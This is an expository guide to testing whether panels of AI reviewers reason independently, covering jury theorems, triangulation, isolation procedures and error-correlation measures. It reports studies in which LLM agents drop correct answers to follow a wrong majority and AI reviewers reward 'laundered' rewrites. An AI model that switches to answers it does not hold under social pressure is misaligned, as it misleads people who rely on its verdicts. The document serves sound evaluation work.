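# How to Show That Several AI Reviewers Have Reasoned Independently

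## What agreement between AI reviewers can and cannot prove

An AI reviewer is a language model, together with its instructions and tools, that judges a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a computer program or a factual claim, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. People often consult several reviewers at once, as a panel, and treat agreement among them as a sign that the verdict is right. According to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), peer review by language models reached production scale in 2026. Organisations also use panels to check facts, review code and screen decisions.

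AI reviewers may agree because each worked through the item and the item supports the verdict. They may also agree because they share training data, instructions, or evidence, or because they saw one another's answers. Agreement of this second kind is called algorithmic agreement. Either kind can make a panel unanimous, so the vote count alone cannot show that its members reasoned independently.

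### What three favourable verdicts are worth

Suppose a researcher sends a new astrophysics paper to three models from three companies, and all three rate it as sound. Before reading the reviews, the researcher thought there was a 50% chance that the paper contained a serious error. How much should the reviews change that estimate?

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If each reviewer is 80% accurate on both sound and flawed papers, it calls a sound paper "sound" with probability 0.8 and a flawed paper "sound" with probability 0.2. One "sound" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises even odds that the paper is sound to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

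If the three reviewers err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so three "sound" verdicts put the odds that the paper is sound at 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the reviewers are instead the same model, and the second and third verdicts always repeat the first, the probability of three "sound" verdicts is still 0.8 for a sound paper and 0.2 for a flawed one, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Panels that share only some of their errors usually fall between these figures. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

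A user who sees only the votes cannot tell a correct unanimous verdict from a wrong one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula for the probability that a unanimous verdict is right. It is 1/(1 + (q/p)^K) for K independent reviewers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. For three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, this is 64/65, because they are unanimously right 51.2% of the time and unanimously wrong 0.8% of the time. Correlated errors raise the 0.8%, and the user cannot see this from the votes either.

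The assumed 80% is as questionable as the assumed independence. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics preprints and used the same one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee report. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. If the misses were independent, an average planted error would escape all three with probability 0.395 × 0.633 × 0.881, about 22%. For a paper that contains either one such error or none, three "sound" verdicts would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.22, or about 4.5. For misrepresented citations, which the same models caught 22%, 9% and 4% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.5. Even when reviewers are perfectly independent, three "sound" verdicts are still rather weak evidence if each reviewer misses most errors.

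### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who published a theorem about majority decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form. A group chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of them correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Competence: every member is right with the same probability, and that probability exceeds one half.
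- Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

If three independent reviewers are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At 80% accuracy this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%, and with five reviewers it rises to 94.2%. The competence condition matters because when each reviewer's accuracy is below 50%, the majority is less likely to be right than a single reviewer. If three reviewers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

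The 89.6% is lower than the earlier 98.5% because it describes the panel before anyone has seen the votes. The panel's three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, are unanimous in 52% of cases, and when they are, they are right 98.5% of the time. In the other 48%, they split two to one. The dissenting verdict then cancels one of the other two, so the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

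Competent reviewers ought to agree, since each verdict tracks the same truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, illustrate this with a court: if jurors are competent, one vote of "guilty" makes guilt more probable, which makes the next vote of "guilty" more probable too. This correlation is harmless, but a panel does need conditional independence, meaning that once the truth about the item is fixed, knowing one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

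Reviewers can fail this condition without communicating. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather inclines every juror to see the good in the defendant. Even among innocent defendants, one "innocent" vote is then evidence that the weather is sunny, and so that the next juror is more likely to vote "innocent" too. A friendly phrase in a shared prompt could similarly incline every model on a panel toward a favorable judgment.

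Shared evidence limits how accurate a panel of any size can be. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't help, because they all see the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case in ten, the limit for a panel of AI reviewers is 90%, however well they read it.

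If we compare only cases with the same truth and the same common causes, such as the weather, the prompt and the evidence, the reviewers' votes become independent. But Condorcet's jury theorem also requires reviewers to be right more than half the time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this condition fails among cases where the evidence misleads, because reviewers are mostly wrong there. A claim that reviewers are "independent" is therefore incomplete until it states what is held fixed.

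### Three senses of independence

People use "independence" for at least three properties of a panel of reviewers. Causal independence means that no reviewer influenced another and that no common source, apart from the item itself, shaped their verdicts. Statistical independence means that their errors coincide no more often than a stated baseline predicts. For two reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time, the simplest baseline is that both are wrong on 4% of items. Independence of reasons means that the verdicts rest on different grounds. None of these properties guarantees either of the others.

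Two pieces of evidence can be causally separate without being statistically independent. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) illustrates this with a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and a trace of type A blood, and the tests for hair and blood share no substantive assumptions. Blond hair occurs in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, and so does type A blood. Each clue alone favours La Jolla by 1.5 to 1, and multiplying them as if they were independent would give 2.25 to 1. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so together the clues favour the other suspects by 2 to 1. With AI reviewers, dependence more commonly arises because an item is hard. For example, two models with nothing in common can both miss the same sign error because it is difficult to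 see.

Conversely, two reviewers can match the baseline for joint errors without being independent. Suppose both are built on one model, and one is instructed to look for whatever the other tends to overlook. Their common training makes them more likely to err together, but the instruction may offset this effect exactly, leaving the number of joint errors at the baseline. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) warned psychologists that a correlation of zero can result from a positive and a negative dependence of equal size.

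Different reasons do not secure the other two properties either. Suppose one reviewer checks a paper's regression and another checks its predictions by simulation, and both use a data table that the author invented. Their grounds differ, yet they have a common source and will go wrong together. Conversely, two separately built reviewers may add up the same column of figures in the same way, each with occasional random slips. They have identical grounds and independent errors, and their agreement is good evidence that the total is right. (Reviewers can also agree for reasons that conflict, as the raters in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) did.)

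The calculation that gave 64 to 1 requires only statistical independence. Separate origins and different methods still matter, because a count of joint errors covers only the items already checked. Knowing that the reviewers differ in these ways gives some reason to expect joint errors to stay rare on new items, while a low count without that knowledge gives much less.

### Triangulation

Scientists faced the problem of untrustworthy agreement long before language models. They usually address it through triangulation, which means reaching the same conclusion in several ways whose likely errors have different causes. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the practice back to Aristotle.

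In their work on psychological tests, Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. In one of their examples, which uses 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with scores on a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings evidently reflected the rating method far more than the traits.

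Running one model several times belongs at the reliability end of that scale, because matching runs show little more than that the model is consistent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks with known answers. They estimated how strongly the reviewers' underlying tendencies to err were correlated, where 1 would mean that the reviewers are clones. Repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00. Pairs of openly downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.6, which is still far from zero.

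Wimsatt explained the appeal of multiple routes with the arithmetic behind the 0.8% above. If each of m routes fails independently with probability p₀, all of them fail with probability p₀ raised to the power m. He also described how this argument goes wrong, which he called "illusory robustness". Nearly all of twelve mathematical models in evolutionary biology implied that group selection, natural selection acting on whole groups of organisms, could matter only under rare conditions. The models had been built by biologists both friendly and hostile to the idea. The biologist Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection was a strong force. When Wade went back to the models, he found five recurring assumptions, all biologically unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model included at least three of them. The modellers had all simplified in the same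 direction without anyone noticing, even though they had not copied one another's conclusion.

In the early 2000s, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann applied Bayesian networks to this problem, using diagrams whose arrows show which evidence depends on which assumptions. Stegenga and Menon use them to state when agreement should count in full. Likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. This condition fails when several pieces of evidence rest on the same doubtful assumption. For example, from the 1950s, biologists saw a supposed organ of the bacterial cell, the mesosome, under both light and electron microscopes, but it was an artefact of how they had prepared the samples.

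Reviewers can safely share an assumption that is practically certain, such as ordinary arithmetic. A conclusion may also be true even though the agreement behind it was not independent. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits in bacteria. Critics fairly objected that all six depended on one purification step, which might have left traces of protein, but the conclusion was correct.

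Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, doubts that independence is the right standard, using the example of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens in case the motion was peculiar to that plant, then powdered minerals in case a sexual or vital force caused it. The particles still moved. These experiments were far from independent, since they used the same liquid, the same lighting and much the same apparatus. Each was valuable because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

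Schupbach turns this into a criterion for when a new method adds support for a hypothesis. It applies when several methods have produced the same result, the favoured hypothesis and a rival both explain their agreement, and accepting the rival would leave the favoured hypothesis with nothing to explain. A new method then adds support for the favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis leads us to expect the same result, the rival leads us to expect a different one, and the result is the same.

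Stegenga and Menon deny that this makes probabilistic independence a poor account of diverse evidence, though they concede that scientists can seldom verify independence in practice. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report that some philosophers go further and hold that the evidence robustness seems to provide is always illusory. Panels of AI reviewers can be used without settling this dispute. Conditional independence justifies a number such as 64 to 1, but Schupbach's criterion is more useful for choosing which reviewer to add next, and reviewers that are far from independent can meet it.

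### The rival explanations

When reviewers on a panel agree, the favoured hypothesis is that each analysed the item and the item merits the verdict. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) says that shared training data, prompts, evidence, scoring rubrics and systematic errors weaken this inference. Copying, easy items and mistakes in the answer key (the set of verdicts accepted as correct) also weaken it.

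| Rival explanation | How it produces agreement, or the look of independence | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | The models learned the same mistakes or preferences | Counting joint errors on items with known answers |
| Shared instructions | One prompt or rubric steers every reviewer to the same verdict | Changing the instructions and leaving the item alone |
| Shared evidence | All the reviewers depend on one misleading or incomplete source | Giving reviewers different sources, or altering the source |
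| Copying | A reviewer saw another's answer and adopted it | Isolating the reviewers and keeping records of what each one saw |
| Easy items | Almost any reviewer would get the item right | Comparing agreement with what the item's difficulty predicts |
| Faulty answer key | The key contains the reviewers' own mistake, so a shared error counts as a success | Rechecking the key by a separate method |

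Easy items differ from the rest of the table because the reviewers' verdict may be correct. Their agreement is still weak evidence of independence, since a hundred unanimous verdicts on obvious cases show almost nothing about whether the reviewers would fail together on a hard one. A faulty answer key can also make reviewers look less independent than they are. If the key is wrong and two reviewers are right, their correct answers count as a shared error.

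There is direct evidence for several of these rival explanations of agreement. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two AI judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated literature reviews. Their agreement with each other stayed above 0.7 on every quality, including those where they matched human experts poorly, so agreement did not mean expert-level judgement. The study attributes the agreement to shared preferences, perhaps for fluent prose and tidy formatting. That is plausible, but the agreement could come from shared training or from asking both judges the same question in the same way, and the result does not separate the two. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) identifies gaps in shared sources and shared knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which models' training data end) as faults that can remain after two reviews. It uses disagreement between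 models to flag cases for checking, but does not treat agreement as enough to close a case.

The three favourable reviews of the astrophysics paper can be tested in the same way as Brown's pollen. Running one of the models again would rule out little beyond a chance fluctuation. Adding a fourth company's model would test for a quirk shared by the first three, but would not vary the prompt or the evidence. Changing the prompt would be a better use of the money. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced their one-sentence request with 978 lines of detailed instructions, Gemini's detection rate on astrophysics rose from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude's from 36.7% to 53.3%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. Two of the three reviewers might well not repeat their "sound" verdict under the long prompt.

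For misquoted citations, the change should instead be in the evidence the reviewer sees, because a reviewer that has not opened the cited papers can only go by memory. The one system in the astrophysics test that had to retrieve and read them caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. The advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature. So for the astrophysics paper, a favourable verdict from the reviewer that reads the sources would be evidence against a possibility that the first three verdicts had left open, that the paper misquotes its sources. It would not rule this out, because that reviewer still misses more than half of such errors.

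## Keep the reviewers apart and record what they share

Before reading any verdict, the organiser of a panel can record what the reviewers have in common and keep them from seeing each other's answers. Both are much harder to do afterwards, because companies replace their models, search results change, and if a reviewer sees another verdict before writing its own, the organiser can't tell from its review what it would have concluded alone.

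### What to put on record

An organiser can establish some of what the reviewers share, but other parts are known only to the companies that built the models.

| What to record | What an outsider can establish | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and developer | Company, model name, exact version and date of the run | Unannounced updates, the base model behind a product, the contents of the training data |
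| Training on another model's outputs | Whatever model cards, licences and technical reports disclose | Undisclosed use of another model's answers, and its extent |
| Instructions and rubric | Every word the organiser sent | Hidden system prompts, and the guidelines behind the model's training |
| Documents and search results | The files supplied, the search queries and the pages returned | How the company's search engine ranks pages |
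| Tools | Names, settings and outputs of the tools the organiser supplied | Filters and other software that run on the company's servers |
| Who saw whose work | Complete message logs | Whether the training data included earlier reviews of the same item |

Someone judging another organisation's panel can establish even less, because the middle column is limited to what that organisation publishes. Where a developer has disclosed nothing, the entry should read "unknown", not "none".

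The exact version matters because two versions of one model can behave like different reviewers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared versions 4.6 and 5.5 of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 57 papers. The two versions ranked the papers similarly (correlation 0.73), but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. Disagreement over verdicts is therefore poor evidence of independence, since two reviewers may rank papers in much the same order and differ mainly in how strict they are. The same caution applies to *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), in which four models reviewed 200 published journal articles. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

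Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can connect reviewers that look unrelated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model. A panel with one of each would have base models from two companies, but both reviewers would have learned from R1. DeepSeek disclosed this, but outsiders have no reliable way to detect distillation that a company doesn't disclose.

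A simple first measure of document overlap is the fraction of documents that reviewers have in common. If two reviewers each retrieve ten pages and six are the same, the overlap is 0.6. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varied a similar ratio among simulated traders to test whether shared documents make them herd.

Counting pages can still understate the overlap, because two news stories based on one press release are really one source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents (language models acting with some autonomy) read the same feed of messages. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge who could see the original material. Agents could explain their conclusion differently while relying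 on the same unverified connection between facts. The study suggests recording which passages support each conclusion and which connections the agent added itself.

Some conferences publish their reviews online, so a model asked about a 2022 paper may have seen the human verdicts on it during training (last row of the table). The organiser can reduce this risk by choosing items newer than every reviewer's knowledge cutoff.

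### How to isolate the reviewers

The following procedure stops reviewers from copying one another and leaves evidence that outsiders can check.

1. Fix the item and the plan. Save one copy of the paper, program or claim, complete the record above, and write down how many reviewers will run and how many times.
2. Open a new session for each reviewer. Turn off memory features, and allow no common folder, notes or chat history.
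3. Send only the item, the instructions and the chosen documents. Leave out the other reviewers' verdicts, any comments about them, and the answer the organiser expects.
4. Ask for a verdict, reasons and a confidence level in a single reply. A probability, such as "70% likely that the paper contains a serious error", is more useful than "fairly confident" because the organiser can later compare it with the outcomes.
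5. Commit the replies before anyone exchanges anything. Store each one with its date and full log, where no reviewer or later step can change it.
6. Count the agreement in these first-round replies.
7. Hold a discussion only after that, if at all, and save the later answers beside the first ones without overwriting them.
8. Give a summarising model copies to work from, require it to cite the reply behind each statement, and let an ordinary program count the stored verdicts.

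To convince outsiders that nobody edited a reply, the organiser can publish the reply's cryptographic hash at step 5. This is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Outsiders can't tell from the hashes whether the organiser ran the panel ten times and published hashes only for the set of replies that agreed most, which is why the plan in step 1 states the number of runs. Stating the number helps only if the organiser publishes the plan beforehand or an outsider can inspect the account's usage logs.

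The restriction on summaries is there because a summary can drop a reviewer's reservations without readers noticing. A reviewer might write "probably sound, but I could not check the data", which a summariser may shorten to "sound". If it did this to three reviewers with the same reservation, the summary would show three unqualified approvals, and readers would not learn that none of the three could check the data. The summariser is also a language model, so it may share the reviewers' blind spots.

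*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps the first round separate from the discussion. In that round, each agent receives the question, search results that all the agents get, and documents that only it can see, and gives one answer. In every later round, it writes a private answer that no other agent will see, a public answer for the group, and the label of any document it wants to share. Differences between the private and public answers reveal some conformity. However, the agent writes its later private answers after reading what the others have shared, so only its first answer is free of the group's influence.

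### What happens when reviewers see one another's answers

Language models can follow a majority even when they have no reason to. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied whether groups of agents choosing between two options would settle on one. Neither option was correct, and the agents had no leader, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to cooperate, as ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* explains. Some of the most capable models still converged on the same choice. This is harmless when either choice will do, but a review has a right answer, and reviewers who follow the majority can agree on a wrong one.

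*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested what agents do when the majority is wrong. An agent first answered alone a question that takes two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. If it answered correctly, scripted peers then all stated the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. With three peers, the share of agents that switched to the wrong answer was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a single peer, at most 10% switched. Adding peers did not always increase switching, since Gemma's rate fell to 8% with five peers.

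When Ni and Zou replaced the agent's own first answer with a note that it had submitted one, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 89% of questions instead of 8%. An organiser who allows discussion should therefore probably keep each reviewer's first answer visible to that reviewer. The evidence is limited, because the four models were fairly small and the peers in these conditions were always wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the same practice would make reviewers ignore good corrections.

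Ni and Zou then used a technique that decodes which words a model is poised to produce at intermediate stages of its computation. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the wrong capital still represented the country behind their original answer. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a unanimous panel has been persuaded.

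This effect can occur without explicit votes. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents from nine models read ambiguous public comments with no vote or majority label attached. Some abandoned correct private judgments to match what they inferred the group thought, even though the group's recorded private judgments could be quite different. Revealing those judgments corrected many of these errors. Step 3 therefore excludes even casual remarks about the other reviewers.

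An organiser can measure the effect by borrowing the design of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). Agents chose and rated items from a catalogue one after another, and each saw how many earlier agents had recommended each item. The experiment repeated this in several parallel "worlds" with the same model, items and procedure, and also collected choices from agents that saw no counts. If the worlds end up with different favourites, the cause is probably chance variation in the early choices, since the items' quality was the same in every world. For a panel, the organiser would run the reviewers once in isolation and several times in discussion, with a different reviewer speaking first each time.

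Discussion can also make a panel more accurate. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) followed more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. Their collective accuracy on mathematics questions rose because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which had no correct answer, opinions often shifted toward the political right.

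A panel may therefore have good reason to confer, but agreement reached through discussion can't be counted in the same way as independent agreement. Suppose one of three reviewers finds a real error in a proof and convinces the other two. The final verdict is better than a majority vote would have been, but it rests on one reviewer's discovery. Multiplying three likelihood ratios, as in the calculation that gave 64 to 1, would count that discovery three times.

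### Why separate sessions don't remove common training

Isolation prevents reviewers from reading each other's answers, but they can still share errors learned in training. If two models learned the same incorrect formula from the same textbooks, both can apply it in separate sessions and report the same wrong result. Even a perfect log of the review would show no contact between them.

Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 20% of items. A shared blind spot makes both err on 10% of items, and on the other 90% each errs independently with probability 1/9, which brings each reviewer's total error rate to 20%. If they work in isolation, both are wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%, of items. If the second reviewer copied the first, both would be wrong on 20%, and if their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong on only 4%.

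Choosing models from different companies may reduce the blind spots they share, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differ.

Reviewers who are kept apart can still share evidence, which can make them fail on the same cases. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight AI systems damaged records to repair. Either all eight received the same damaged version, or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was almost identical, at 59.9% with the common version and 59.2% with separate ones, but all eight systems failed on 7.0% of records with the common version and 4.6% with separate ones. The study did not meet its full standard for confirming this result, so it is only suggestive. It does illustrate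 how an average can conceal the problem, since the whole panel can fail together more often while the average failure rate barely changes.

### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 conference papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI panels in peer review so far. It used 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, with human judgments recorded at four stages. Reviewers first assess a paper separately, its authors answer the criticisms in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair decides whether to accept it. The study put panels of up to eight language models through the same stages. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026).

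Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as one human's scores agree with another's, and Kimi K3 did best. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors, so the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people. If their errors had been no more correlated than human errors, they should have done about as well as eight people. Even combined, the eight reviews also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

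The AI reviewers shifted together through rebuttal, discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Discussion did bring gains in mathematics, plausibly because a correct solution is often easy to recognise once someone proposes it, whereas there is no similarly quick way to check a paper's merit.

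Separate experiments used nine AI models as adjudicators for the final decision. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. For one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejection after reading the human ones. The adjudicators' unanimity therefore depended partly on which reviews they read.

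Wei, Mueller and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores. A remedy can achieve one of these goals without the other. Telling reviewers not to conform may spread out their scores, but a reviewer that disagrees for the sake of it adds noise and no new information about the paper. Pointing out missed weaknesses may help every reviewer, but giving them all the same hint adds to what they share. Using more diverse models helps only if the added models make different mistakes. These explanations are likely, though the headline result does not establish them. They suggest that anyone offering a remedy for correlated reviewers should report accuracy and error correlation together, since improving one alone is easy.

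These results all measure error against recorded human judgment, which may differ from the truth. Machine-learning conferences sometimes reject good papers, so the nine adjudicators could have been right about the paper they accepted. Using human judgment as the standard can also exaggerate the contrast between AI and human panels. If every human reviewer overvalues fashionable topics, that bias is built into the human scores and doesn't appear as an error. When the AI reviewers all rightly depart from human taste, their correct judgments count as shared errors.

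Human reviews may not be purely human either, because some people use language models to write them. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) warns that a review may not be human-written even if AI detectors do not flag it.

The figure for missed weaknesses needs the most care. The study's main measure gives the models no credit for valid concerns that no human raised. A second group of humans might also have missed a large share of the first group's points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and its abstract reports an overlap of only 3% between pairs of human reviewers. The comparison of error correlations is stronger evidence against the AI panel because it applies the same measure to human and AI reviewers.

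### Good reviews can still be too similar

Evidence that AI reviews resemble one another goes beyond their scores. In *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI-generated reviews from ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and found a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviewers agreed excessively both within and across papers. Agreement about one paper might reflect that paper's real faults. Excessive agreement across papers is harder to explain that way, because the papers differ while the reviewers' habits stay the same.

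Baumann and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. They call this "paper laundering". If the rewrite doesn't change the science, the higher scores must come from the presentation. Reviewers that all favour the same style would then each give a laundered paper a favourable verdict, even if they were kept apart.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) is much more favourable to AI reviewing. The study used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts, and the 134 human reviews those papers had received. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper in an isolated session under two conditions. In one it had only the paper and the human reviewers' guidelines, and in the other it had a purpose-built prompt and web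 search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

The bioinformatician Heng Li disputes this in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li objects that an AI judge may favour AI reviews because AI models think alike, citing Baumann and colleagues, and that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for a preference for that style, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. Neither test rules out that Claude and GPT-5.5 have similar ideas about which criticisms are worth making. King and Worthington write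 that the reviewer and the judge "share no lineage", but an outsider can confirm only that different companies built them.

Even if King and Worthington are entirely right about quality, their study provides little evidence about independence, because it produced one AI review per paper in each condition, both from the same model. It could not show what a second company's model would have added, and the researchers state that they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing.

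Reviewers who are individually better can form a worse panel if they miss the same errors. Suppose a human reviewer finds 40% of a paper's errors and an AI reviewer finds 60%. Three human reviewers whose misses are independent would together overlook 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the errors. Three AI reviewers that always find the same errors would overlook 40%, and adding more like them would not help. If the AI reviewers' misses were independent, they would overlook only 0.4³, or 6.4%. Real AI panels fall somewhere between these two AI cases. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, the correlation between two systems' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

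*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of Nature-family papers, measured both the quality of reviews and how much they overlapped. Its abstract reports that a reviewing agent built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined quality score, against 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers also raised issues that no human had mentioned, which made up 26% of the total. Yet pairs of AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, seven times the human rate, and the scientists noted that a second or third AI reviewer often added little to the first. In one example, all three AI reviewers of a paper on simulating atoms raised overlapping criticisms. GPT-5.2 wrote that a claim of needing 1,000 times less data might be inflated, because the test data closely resembled the training data. That criticism may well be correct, and an editor would want to hear it, but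 it is not three times as credible because it appeared in three reviews.

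## Measure shared error on questions with known answers

To find out how often isolated reviewers still err together, an organiser can give them items with known answers and compare their errors.

Accurate reviewers agree often even when they are independent, so comparing how often reviewers agree isn't enough. Two independent reviewers who are each right on 90% of two-way verdicts, such as "sound" or "flawed", are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two reviewers who are each right only 80% of the time can also agree on 82% if they share more than half of their errors, but a second opinion is far more useful in the first pair.

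### Why shared mistakes are informative

Two reviewers' correct answers match because they are correct, but a match between their wrong answers needs another explanation.

Examiners use shared wrong answers to detect copying. Holland (1996), *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, describes the K-index, which the American organisation Educational Testing Service uses to judge whether two people's wrong answers match suspiciously often. *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, a guide to a similar method, gives the example of two examinees who missed the same 20 questions and chose the same wrong option on 18. If each question had three wrong options and examinees picked among them at random, about one in 4 million such pairs would match on 18 or more.

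Editors of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from a common ancestor. Two copies may both preserve the author's words without being closely related. If both omit the same line, the scribes probably worked from copies that already lacked it. Editors give less weight to mistakes that scribes often make independently, such as skipping from one word to the same word further down the page.

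AI reviewers' matching errors need a similar correction, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. An excess of matching errors also doesn't show whether copying or common training caused it.

### Count the items that both get wrong

Suppose two reviewers answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. Each gets 200 wrong, and both are wrong on 110 of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40.

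| | Second reviewer right | Second reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer right | 710 | 90 |
| First reviewer wrong | 90 | 110 |

The error correlation, φ, expresses this excess on a scale from −1 to 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong, then

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here φ is (0.11 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.44. It would be 0 if joint errors were as frequent as expected from the error rates, and 1 if the reviewers erred on exactly the same items. The second reviewer is right on 90 of the 200 questions that the first gets wrong, whereas an independent reviewer of the same accuracy would be right on 160.

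Error consistency is a closely related measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image-recognition systems with people. It starts from c_obs, the share of items on which both reviewers are right or both are wrong, and compares this with c_exp, the share that independent reviewers would reach:

c_exp = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

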